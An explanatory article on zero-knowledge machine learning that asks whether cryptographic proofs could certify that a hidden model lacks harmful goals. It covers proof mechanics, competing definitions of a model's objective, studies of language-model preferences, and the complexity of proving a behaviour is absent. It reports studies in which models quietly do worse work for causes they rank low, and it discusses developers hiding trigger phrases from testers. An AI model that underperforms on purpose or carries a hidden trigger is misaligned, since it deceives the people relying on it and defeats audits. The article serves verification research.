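# What zero-knowledge proofs can certify about a neural network's objectives

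## What does a zero-knowledge proof about a neural network show?

A zero-knowledge proof is a protocol that lets someone convince a checker that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s for statements about numbers. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have applied it to neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers called weights. This field is called zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML. It lets the owner of a secret network prove a precise statement about the weights without publishing them. Whether such a statement could ever be about the goals a network pursues, rather than what it computed, depends first on how the proofs work.

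The usual setting has two parties who distrust each other. A company runs a model on its own machines, sells access to it and keeps the weights secret because they are valuable. A customer sends an input and gets an output back, but can't tell how the company produced it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that the company could serve a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than the one it advertises. The law can also prevent a model's owner from revealing the weights. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that trains a model to predict patients' risk levels. The weights may reveal health records, so the hospital cannot lawfully show them to the people who want to check the model.

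*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced the framework that all later work uses. A prover tries to establish a statement, and a verifier asks questions and decides whether to accept it. In zkML, the prover holds the secret weights. The witness is the secret data that makes the statement true. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a citizen who claims a benefit reserved for people who earn less than $30,000. The threshold is public, the citizen's income is the witness, and the office learns only that the income is below the threshold.

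Any proof system must meet two conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with negligible probability. Some chance of error always remains because the verifier relies on random questions, but repeating the protocol can make it arbitrarily small. Goldwasser and her co-authors observed that the verifier needs to trust only its own coin tosses, not the prover. Many systems now in use offer a slightly weaker form of soundness, which holds only against provers who lack the computing power to break the underlying cryptography.

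Zero knowledge is the harder property to define. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), the journal version of the same paper, calls a protocol zero-knowledge if the verifier could have computed everything it sees during the protocol by itself, given only that the statement is true. The 1985 version illustrates this with a reporter who is considering calling a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could type out conversations at home that nobody could tell from the real ones, the call would teach him nothing. The guarantee must hold even when the verifier cheats and asks questions designed to trick the prover into revealing something.

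### Turning a network into arithmetic

Proof systems work with whole numbers in a finite field, which for present purposes means the integers from 0 up to some large prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p. Neural networks work with decimals. Quantization bridges the gap by replacing the decimals with integers. In the scheme that Zhong and colleagues use, each number x becomes an integer close to x multiplied by a fixed scaling factor. With a factor of 256, a weight of 0.73 becomes 187, which stands for about 0.7305. Multiplying two such integers also multiplies their scaling factors, so the computation has to rescale and round as it goes along. The proof then concerns the integer version of the network. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for auditing trained language models, likewise makes its proofs on an integer copy of the weights. (Whether that copy is the one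 that customers actually use is a separate problem.)

Most of a network's computation consists of multiplying vectors of numbers by matrices of weights. These products suit a finite field well because they need only addition and multiplication. But networks also apply non-linear steps between the products, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Comparing a number with zero is awkward to express as additions and multiplications. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) presented *SafetyNets*, which they believed to be the first method for verifying deep networks run on an untrusted server. It avoids the difficulty by allowing only networks that square their intermediate values, with an exception for the final layer.

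Later systems use lookup tables instead. A public table lists every permitted pair of input and output for the non-linear function, and the prover shows that each pair in the computation appears in the table, without revealing which rows it used. This also works for the exponentials in a language model's attention mechanism. *Jolt Atlas* (2026), a zkML system that relies heavily on lookups, notes that non-linear steps can otherwise require more computation than any other part of the proof.

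A commitment ties the proof to a particular model. It is a short public string that the prover computes from the weights. It must be hiding, so that the string reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so that the prover cannot later produce different weights that fit the same string. The prover can later open the commitment at a chosen position by revealing the value there, with evidence that it agrees with the string. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a design for checking language models, the provider commits to the weights once, when it registers the model, and every later proof refers to that commitment.

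### A network with one neuron

A simple example is a network with two inputs, one neuron and no bias term. Its weights are 3 and −2. On the input (4, 5), the neuron computes 3 × 4 − 2 × 5 = 2, and ReLU leaves the 2 unchanged because it is positive.

| Item | Value | Visible to the verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the network | two inputs, one neuron, ReLU | yes |
| Input | (4, 5) | yes |
| Output | 2 | yes |
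| Commitment to the weights | a short string | yes |
| Weights | (3, −2) | no |
| Sum before ReLU | 2 | no |
| Random number mixed into the commitment | a long integer | no |

Without the random number, a verifier could try every pair of small weights until one reproduced the string. The layout is public in this example, which is common. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), for instance, both parties know how the neurons connect, and the prover commits to the weights and the intermediate values. Some zkML systems can also hide the layout.

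Suppose the field uses p = 101, which is far too small for real use but makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The weight −2 becomes 99, and the sum becomes 3 × 4 + 99 × 5 = 507, which leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 101. The prover must show that it knows hidden numbers w₁, w₂ and z for which 4w₁ + 5w₂ = z, that the pair (z, 2) appears in the ReLU table, and that w₁ and w₂ are the numbers inside the commitment. If the prover reported an output of 7 instead, z would have to be 7 to match the table, and the committed weights would no longer satisfy the equation.

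The proof's value depends heavily on the commitment. Without it, the prover would be claiming only that some weights turn (4, 5) into 2. That claim is true but worthless, because anyone can find such weights, and (−2, 2) also works. With a large network, the prover has even more freedom to pick weights that produce a desired answer.

Zero knowledge means only that the proof reveals nothing beyond what the public statement already discloses. The outputs can still reveal the weights. The customer already knows from the public input and output that 4w₁ + 5w₂ = 2. If it now asks for the output on (1, 0) and receives 3, it learns that w₁ = 3 and can work out that w₂ = −2. The outputs would have revealed both weights even if the company had never made a proof.

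### Checking a large computation at a random point

A verifier that had to repeat every multiplication would gain little from a proof. Random checks solve this, and they work even for someone who knows no cryptography. Take the matrices A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and suppose that someone claims their product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Rather than multiply A by B, the checker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. With r = (1, 2):

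- Br = (17, 23), and so A(Br) = (63, 143).
- Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143).

The two agree. If the claimed matrix had ended in 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (63, 145), and the checker would have rejected the matrix.

A wrong matrix can occasionally pass the check. If the second row of C were (45, 49), then Cr would still be (63, 143), because the two errors cancel for this particular r. They do not cancel for r = (1, 3), where the true second entry is 193 and the false matrix gives 192. A cheat therefore needs to know r in advance. When the checker draws the entries of r uniformly from a field with p elements, any given wrong matrix passes with probability at most 1/p. For p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the prime Ghodsi and colleagues use, that is less than one in 10¹⁸. This method, known as Freivalds' algorithm, saves more multiplications as the matrices grow. For matrices with 4,096 rows and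 columns, it takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion for the schoolbook product.

It still requires the checker to have all three matrices, and a customer facing a secret model does not have them all. Most provers for large networks rely on a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single random point. For example, the entry 22 in the matrix C is the sum 1 × 6 + 2 × 8. The line a(X) = 1 + X equals 1 at X = 0 and 2 at X = 1, and the line b(X) = 6 + 2X equals 6 and 8 at the same points. Their product a(X)b(X) therefore gives the first term of the sum at X = 0 and the second at X = 1. The protocol runs as follows.

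1. The prover sends the product of the two lines, h(X) = 6 + 8X + 2X².
2. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 6 + 16 = 22.
3. The verifier picks a random value, say 10, and computes h(10) = 286.
4. It remains to check that a(10) × b(10) is also 286. It is: 11 × 26.

A prover who claimed 23 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 6 + 9X + 2X², to pass the second step. Two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree at no more than two points, so a check at a random X from a large field will almost certainly detect the false claim. At X = 10, the false polynomial gives 296.

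Longer sums take more rounds. Each round removes one variable and halves the number of terms left, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes twelve rounds. Ghodsi and colleagues show that a false claim survives with probability at most nd/p, where n is the number of rounds, d is the degree of the polynomial and p is their prime. For twelve rounds and degree 2, this is about one in 10¹⁷. To check a matrix product, the verifier picks one random point on a polynomial that encodes the layer's entire output, rather than checking every entry. A single sumcheck then reduces the claim about that point to claims about one point of the weights and one point of the previous layer. The protocol repeats this step from the network's output back to its input, which the verifier knows and can check directly.

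The remaining claims are about the weights, such as a(10) = 11 in the example if A is a weight matrix. In *SafetyNets* the verifier held the weights and computed these values itself, so the protocol protected the customer from a cheating server but hid nothing. When the weights are secret, the prover instead opens its commitment at the required point, but without further protection this leaks information about the weights. Knowing that a(10) = 11 gives the verifier one equation in the two entries of that row, and an opening at a second point would reveal both. ZKProof (2020), a standards initiative for this kind of cryptography, therefore warns that sumcheck by itself is not zero-knowledge. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models that does not hide these values, reports that reopening the same committed weights would leak a closed model after about 20,000 proofs. To prevent this,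 Zhong and colleagues have the prover mask the witness with random values before it opens anything. The prototype in *Seal, Then Sample* adds no masking and is not claimed to be zero-knowledge, so a "proof of inference" does not necessarily protect the weights.

The prover must commit to its answer before the verifier chooses r or X, because a prover that knew either beforehand could fit a false answer to it. Most practical systems replace the live exchange with the Fiat–Shamir technique, in which the prover computes its challenges by applying a cryptographic hash function to everything it has sent so far. Changing the answer then changes the challenge. A verifier can check the resulting file without talking to the prover, although Scaramuzza and colleagues note that the usual security argument treats the hash function as an ideal source of randomness.

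### The sentence that the proof establishes

A proof that a model produced a stated output from a stated input is called a proof of inference. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, distinguish it from proofs about test scores and about training, and write its core as the equation f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0. Here x is the input, ŷ the reported output and f_θ the network with secret weights θ. Adding the commitment c gives the full claim:

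> The prover knows integer weights that match the commitment c, and running the agreed network with those weights on the input x gives the output ŷ.

If the proof system is sound, a verifier who accepts the proof can rely on the whole statement. That may be enough for a customer who suspects they are being served a cheaper model, provided that c belongs to the advertised model.

A proof of inference does not show that a model is safe. Ghodsi and colleagues warned in 2017 that their protocol could catch a server's errors in running a network but not the network's own mistakes, and later proofs of inference share that limit. If a model's weights lead it to give dangerous advice, an honest prover can certify that output as easily as any other.

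The longer sentence also covers only one input. The networks with weights (3, −2) and (−2, 2) both return 2 on (4, 5), and the owner of either network could prove this. On (5, 4), the first returns 7 and the second returns 0. A verifier who has seen only the proof for (4, 5) cannot tell which of the two networks it came from.

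## What would a claim about a model's objectives have to state?

A zero-knowledge proof needs a predicate, a precisely defined yes-or-no property of the weights that a computation can check. An example is "On the input (4, 5), the network returns 2." "This model has no harmful goals" won't be a predicate until someone defines, as arithmetic on the weights, what a model's objective is and which objectives are harmful. Researchers have offered at least four accounts of a model's objective, and each leads to a different computation.

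### Four accounts of an objective

The simplest account equates the model's objective with its training objective, the loss or reward function that the training procedure optimises. Engineers write this function in code, so it is unambiguous. But *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything. For example, a designer optimises a bottle cap to hold water in, but the cap doesn't optimise for anything itself. The paper also describes an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors and trains only in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to head for doors or for red things, and both behaviours earn the same reward until a blue door appears. If it has learned to head for red things, the mismatch between its goal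 and the rewarded one is known as goal misgeneralisation.

The training objective is also a fact about how the weights were produced. Two training runs with different loss functions could in principle end at the same weights. The two models would then behave identically on every input, and no predicate on the weights alone could assign them different objectives.

A second account starts from behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea. It takes a candidate utility function, which scores each possible outcome, and models how an agent pursuing that utility would act. The model can have any level of competence but is otherwise as random as possible. The system's goal-directedness is how much better the best-fitting version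 of the model predicts its actions than uniform guessing does.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal chances, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives that move a probability of 80%. The calculation uses natural logarithms:

- The model's average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
- Uniform guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.
- The score is the difference, about 0.19.

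A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A predicate could require a low score for every utility function on a list of harmful ones. One problem is that a model that reliably prevented some harm would fail this test along with a model that reliably caused it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese, for example, also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. This problem is easy to fix, because MacDermott and colleagues describe a signed version of the score that distinguishes the two cases.

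A harder problem is that the algorithm gives only a lower bound on the score when nobody knows which utility function to test. It searches a class of utility functions represented by a neural network, and it may stop before it finds the best one. To certify that a model lacks a goal, a checker would need an upper bound.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, apply the behavioural account to language models by questioning them. Each question describes two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and the model must answer "A" or "B". From the answers, the researchers fit a mean utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

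Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give 50%, and a gap of one combined standard deviation gives about 84%.

This version is much better suited to a proof system than the mouse is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model must answer with a single token, its logits (the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens) act exactly like utilities in a standard economic model of choice. If the logit for "A" is 1.5 higher than for "B" and those are the only two options, the model picks "A" about 82% of the time. With one proof of inference per question, a prover could show that the harmless answer gets the higher logit on every question in a fixed list. The proofs would certify answers to a questionnaire, and researchers disagree about whether such answers reveal an objective.

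The third account concerns the network's internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly within it. On their view, a system's inputs and outputs can't settle whether it is an optimiser. One can point to the search routine and the scoring function in a hand-written chess program, but learned weights don't come with such labels.

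In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for comparable structure in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while it moved through grid mazes to a goal square. They used probes, small classifiers trained on the network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map of the maze and plans several moves long. This is evidence that the model represents goal-relevant information. But the prompt gave the goal square's location, so the map reflects a task the researchers set and doesn't reveal an objective of the model's own.

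Even a complete understanding of how a network works might not be enough to prove that it has no harmful goals. A prover could perhaps show one way to divide the network into a scoring part and a searching part, but the proof would have to rule out every such division in which the scoring part favors harmful outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. If it isn't necessary, a network that pursued something harmful through learned rules of thumb would pass the test.

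The fourth account is causal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't move if someone widened the pipe. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left wins it with probability 0.30. If the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that pursues cheese and has learned of the change will go left.

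The same method can separate goals from means. If the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues point out that, under this account, a policy with frozen weights generally doesn't count as an agent, because it no longer adapts. Similarly, a thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues treat the agent as the policy together with the training process that produced it. A company could therefore truthfully prove that its committed, frozen weights don't adapt to changes in how their outputs cause harm, even if someone had trained them to cause harm.

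Language models complicate this because a prompt can describe the changed consequences, and the same weights may then produce a different action. A checker could compare outputs on pairs of such prompts, but this would test only how the model responds to descriptions of consequences.

In the table below, θ stands for the committed weights.

| Account of the objective | Nearest formal predicate | What a checker would compute | What is missing |
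|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | θ results from running a stated procedure with a stated loss on committed data | Each update step of the training run | A link from the loss to what θ pursues on new inputs |
| Utility that best predicts behaviour | For every utility function on a harmful list, the signed score of θ is below a threshold; or, for every listed question, the harmless answer has the higher logit | The score in a simulated environment; or one run of the network per question | A complete list of harmful utilities, and evidence that the answers guide action |
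| Goal represented inside the network | No part of θ computes a harmful score that another part uses to choose outputs | Whether proposed divisions of the network match its internal activity | A criterion for "represents" and "uses", and a way to exclude divisions nobody has proposed |
| Causal account | Changing how outputs affect a stated harm never changes the policy | The policy before and after each change, using retraining or paired prompts | A model of the world that includes the harm, and a sense in which frozen weights adapt |

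### Two missing definitions

Two problems recur in the table's last column, and solving one would not solve the other. Researchers have no agreed definition of "objective" as a property of weights, and no definition of "harmful" as a property of token sequences, the strings of word fragments that a language model produces.

An objective can be ambiguous even in a small artificial world where harm has an exact definition. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where the reward is +10 on a goal square and −10 on a cliff square. Harm there means landing on the cliff. When they widened the goal to several squares and computed the best policy, that policy headed for the nearest ones. Its behaviour therefore gave stronger evidence for a narrower goal made up of those squares alone than for the wide goal it was computed to optimise.

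Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this kind of ambiguity is general. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and every added condition defines another goal. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Looking inside the network doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to specify the goal that a probe should find.

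Their conclusion may be right, but a certificate doesn't need an objective measure. The benefits office that checks a citizen's income uses a legal definition of income, not a philosophical theory of wealth. Regulators could likewise adopt one definition of "objective" by convention, and a proof could then be exact relative to that definition. People would still have to argue about whether the definition captured their concerns, and a prover would have an incentive to build models that met the definition but not its purpose.

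The definition of harm is harder to settle by convention, because harm depends on what the model's output does in the world, and a proof of inference covers only the computation that produces the tokens. The same tokens, such as a command that deletes a directory, do no damage in a test environment and could be disastrous on a hospital's server.

A claim about a model's objectives has to define them over variables that describe something beyond the model's text, and somebody has to choose those variables. MacDermott and colleagues note that, with a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally directed towards its own actions, and they say we would therefore learn little from measuring a language model against its own output. The choice of variables can also change which goals are identified. Kenton and colleagues show that if a causal model omits the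 thing an agent actually pursues but includes the causes of that thing, their method labels those causes as the goals.

Kenton and colleagues also give a more practical example, a content recommender that maximises predicted clicks rather than real ones. Earlier researchers had proposed this design and judged that it would have no incentive to shift its users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on where the predictor came from. If engineers fitted it to past click data, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the predictor, and through it the recommender's policy. On their account, this can mean that the recommender is influencing people in a goal-directed way. The original diagram of the system didn't specify where the predictor came from, so it could not show whether the recommender was safe.

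A prover could replace "harmful" with the verdict of a fixed classifier run on the model's output. That would give a usable predicate, but a classifier whose only input is the text can't distinguish the test environment from the hospital.

### Do present models have objectives at all?

Both definitions would matter less if current models had no stable objectives. The evidence on this is mixed, and much of it depends on how researchers define coherence.

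Mazeika and colleagues make the main case that language models have coherent preferences. They questioned 23 models about 500 outcomes and looked for cycles, where a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the fitted values were alarming. GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. They concluded that value systems had emerged in a meaningful sense and grew more coherent with scale.

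*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) objects that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. The researchers wrote weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from the same dataset, making 100 ladders of seven steps. A model should choose a better version of an outcome over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, plotted how often the model chose each step, and counted how many of these seven-point curves never fell as the outcome improved.

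| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Curves that never fell, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better with reasoning, but the largest model did worse than the middle one in both settings. The test is strict, since one small dip fails a whole curve. Other language models wrote and checked the ladders, so some reversals may reflect disagreement about what counts as a better version. Even so, the results don't fit well with a single stable utility function that becomes better defined as models grow.

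Models look even less coherent when the choices concern their own circumstances. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gave eight models trade-offs on topics such as shutdown, deletion and oversight. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, they judged only 5 meaningfully coherent, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

Despite these failures, the methods can sometimes find a preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested two levels of risk aversion. For each, it installed a utility function with that level in an open model, and its estimator recovered the level from choices the model had not seen in training. With an ordinary model, however, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and the estimate depends on assumptions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in games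 played over several rounds, the value of an action depends on how far ahead the player plans and how it expects its partner to respond. An observer who gets either wrong can infer the wrong preference.

A coherent ranking of outcomes may also have little to do with what a model works towards. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imagined competition. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Language-model judges compared the entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Entries written under a plain instruction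 to try hard won 76.8% of the time, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it.

This is strong evidence against reading the fitted utilities as general motives. It's weaker evidence that the utilities never affect behaviour, because a model may treat an imaginary sponsor as irrelevant to the quality of an essay. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals.

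*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures whether models use the abilities they have when a task calls for them. Most did so only partly. These studies suggest that current models' choices have real regularities, but that these are patchy and depend heavily on the setting.

If the sceptics are right, "this model has no harmful goals" is true of every current model, including one that readily gives instructions for making a weapon, so proving the claim would not show that a model is safe.

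The usual reply is that a disposition to act can matter whether or not an objective lies behind it. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in some of their mazes. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. We can predict that a key will distract this model without knowing whether it has an objective of collecting keys. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did worse work when the prize would fund a harmful cause. That work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. A customer might care more about this disposition. Many people would welcome it when the cause is harmful, but they would be less pleased if a model quietly did worse work for reasons they didn't share.

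Dispositions are also easier to turn into predicates. "On inputs of this kind, the model gives outputs of that kind" requires no theory of objectives, and a computation can check it on any finite list of inputs. But it still requires a definition of harm, and it gives up much of the appeal of objectives, which is that knowing what a system pursues should help predict what it will do in new situations. For example, Zhou and Ackerman measured a large drop in quality for grant abstracts, where the work for harmful causes won 29.9% of comparisons, but for incident reports the figure was 46.9%, too close to 50% to establish an effect.

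## Which statements about hidden weights can be proved at all?

Suppose regulators agreed on definitions of "objective" and "harmful", so that "this model has no harmful goals" had a precise meaning. The model's owner would still have to prove the claim without revealing the weights. Finding evidence for the claim is harder than keeping the weights secret, because cryptographers showed in the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, a prover can prove in zero knowledge anything it can prove to a verifier at all.

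### From map colouring to neural networks

The central result concerns NP, the class of statements that have a short witness which a computer can check quickly. One example involves a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. It may be very hard to find out whether the points can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, but anyone can check a proposed colouring.

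Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, proved that every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. They begin with a protocol for the colouring problem:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that red might become blue, and locks each point's colour in its own box.
2. The verifier picks one line.
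3. The prover hands over the keys to the boxes at the two ends of that line.
4. The verifier checks that the two colours differ.

The verifier sees only two different random colours in each round. Because the prover reshuffles the colours before every round, the verifier can't piece the rounds together into a colouring. A prover without a valid colouring must have at least one bad line, so in a graph with m lines it gets caught with probability at least 1/m per round. The prover and verifier repeat the protocol m² times. With 100 lines, that means 10,000 rounds, and a cheating prover passes them all with probability below one in 10⁴³. In the digital version, encryption replaces the boxes.

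This matters for neural networks because the colouring problem is NP-complete. A mechanical procedure turns any NP statement into a graph that three colours can colour exactly when the statement is true. It also turns a witness for the statement into a colouring, so a prover who already has the witness needs only ordinary computing power. Nobody would prove anything about a real network this way, since sumcheck and lookup tables are far more efficient, but the theorem settles what is possible. For a hidden network, the statement has this form:

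> There are weights that match the commitment c, and the predicate holds for them.

If an ordinary computer can evaluate the predicate on the weights in a reasonable time, the owner can prove it in zero knowledge.

Some true statements have no known short witness, and a prover can sometimes establish these too. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of two graphs that are really different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. For graphs with 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings to rule out. In their protocol, the verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs, relabels it at random and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs were the same up to relabelling, the prover could only guess, and it would get 40 answers right in a row about once in a trillion attempts. (Further steps are needed to stop a dishonest verifier from using the prover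 to learn about some third graph.)

*Everything provable is provable in zero-knowledge* (Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues, 1988) extended the theorem to every statement that has an interactive proof, again assuming secure encryption. *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990) showed that these are the statements a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

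That class is very large. It includes "no prompt of 1,024 tokens makes this model's next token a given word", because a computer can try the prompts one after another and reuse the same memory. So a prover with unlimited time could prove even this in zero knowledge. (It would need a commitment with only one possible opening, since a prover that powerful could break any commitment that relied on limits to its computing power.)

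A prover can therefore certify a claim about hidden weights if the claim is formally defined and true, and if the prover can find evidence for it and has enough computing power to process that evidence. The difficulty of finding and processing the evidence depends mostly on the claim's logical form.

### Sorting claims by their logical form

The one-neuron network with weights (3, −2) is small enough to show each form. Suppose both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, which makes 121 possible pairs.

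| Form of claim | Example | What the prover needs besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Point | On (4, 5), the output is 2 | One run of the network |
| Finite average | On 20 listed inputs, the mean output is below 10 | One run per listed input |
| Existential | Some input gives an output above 25 | One such input |
| Universal | No input gives an output above 40 | An argument that covers all 121 inputs |
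| Probabilistic | Fewer than 5% of inputs give an output above 25 | A count, or a random sample that leaves some chance of error |
| Historical | The weights came from a stated training run | The training data and a record of the run |

The existential claim is true because (10, 0) gives 30. For the universal claim, the prover could run the network on all 121 inputs, but it doesn't need to, because the largest possible output is ten times the sum of the positive weights, which is 30 here. Comparing this maximum with 40 is enough to check the claim for every input, and the prover can make that comparison on the hidden weights. Data that lets a checker confirm a universal claim without trying every input is called a certificate.

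The four accounts of an objective also lead to predicates of different forms. A questionnaire about preferences gives a list of point claims. "The developer trained this model with that loss function" is a historical claim. "No part of the network computes a harmful score that another part uses to choose outputs" is a universal claim, covering every way of dividing up the network as well as every input. "This model has no harmful goals" is a claim of absence under almost any definition, so it is among the hardest to support.

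### One input proves presence

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied whether some input to a network of ReLU neurons produces a given kind of output. If such an input exists, it is the witness, and a checker can verify it by running the network on it once and looking at the output.

A zero-knowledge proof can even hide that input. If someone found a prompt that makes a model with public weights give instructions for a weapon, they could prove that the prompt exists without publishing it.

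No single output can prove that a model lacks a harmful behavior. Even after a million harmless outputs, the next prompt could produce a harmful one, and a developer who wanted to hide a trigger phrase would choose one that testers were unlikely to try.

Trying every input is feasible only when the inputs are very short. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has 40 billion possible two-token prompts. At 10,000 prompts a second, running them all would take about 46 days, and running every three-token prompt would take about 25,000 years. For prompts of 1,024 tokens, there are 200,000¹⁰²⁴ possibilities, or about 10⁵⁴²⁸. No improvement in hardware will make it possible to try them all, so the prover needs a certificate, and there may not be one small enough to use.

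Complexity theory gives a reason to expect this. Katz and colleagues proved that the existence question for ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing that networks can encode logical puzzles. Suppose each input can only be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and take the condition "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) returns 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. If a network has one such neuron for each condition in a puzzle and outputs their sum, the output is the number of broken conditions. Some input therefore makes the network output 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

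An efficient method that answered this question for every network would solve every problem in NP efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Short certificates of absence for every network would be nearly as surprising, because every instance of an NP problem that has no solution would then have a short, easily checked proof that it has none.

These are worst-case results, so proving a property of a particular network may still be easy. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. One property was that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. The solver proved this for 41 of the networks in a total of about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. It took about 11 hours to find an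 input that violated a different property. Solvers have improved a great deal since 2017, but language models have vastly more neurons than these networks.

Counting the inputs on which a network breaks a given rule is harder than finding out whether there are any. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove that it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle. They define the violation rate as the share of permitted inputs on which the network breaks the rule. If the rule for the one-neuron network is "never output more than 25", four of the 121 inputs break it, a rate of about 3.3%.

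Their exact algorithm keeps cutting the set of inputs in half until each piece is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe pieces. On a small example network, it finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 inputs, or 87.7%. This soon becomes too slow, so they also offer a faster randomised method, whose bound on the rate is correct only with high probability. For language models, the rate also depends heavily on which inputs are counted. Nearly all strings of 1,024 random tokens are gibberish, so a model could have a low violation rate over all such strings and still have a high one on the prompts that people write.

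Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, are no easier. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether some text makes a transformer encoder return a given verdict. (An encoder reads a text and returns a result, whereas a chatbot goes on to generate more text.) The answer depends on what limits apply:

| Limits on the encoder | Can an algorithm always decide? | How hard is it? |
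|---|---|---|
| No limit on text length, expressive attention | No | — |
| Fixed maximum text length | Yes | NP-complete, if difficulty is measured against the maximum length |
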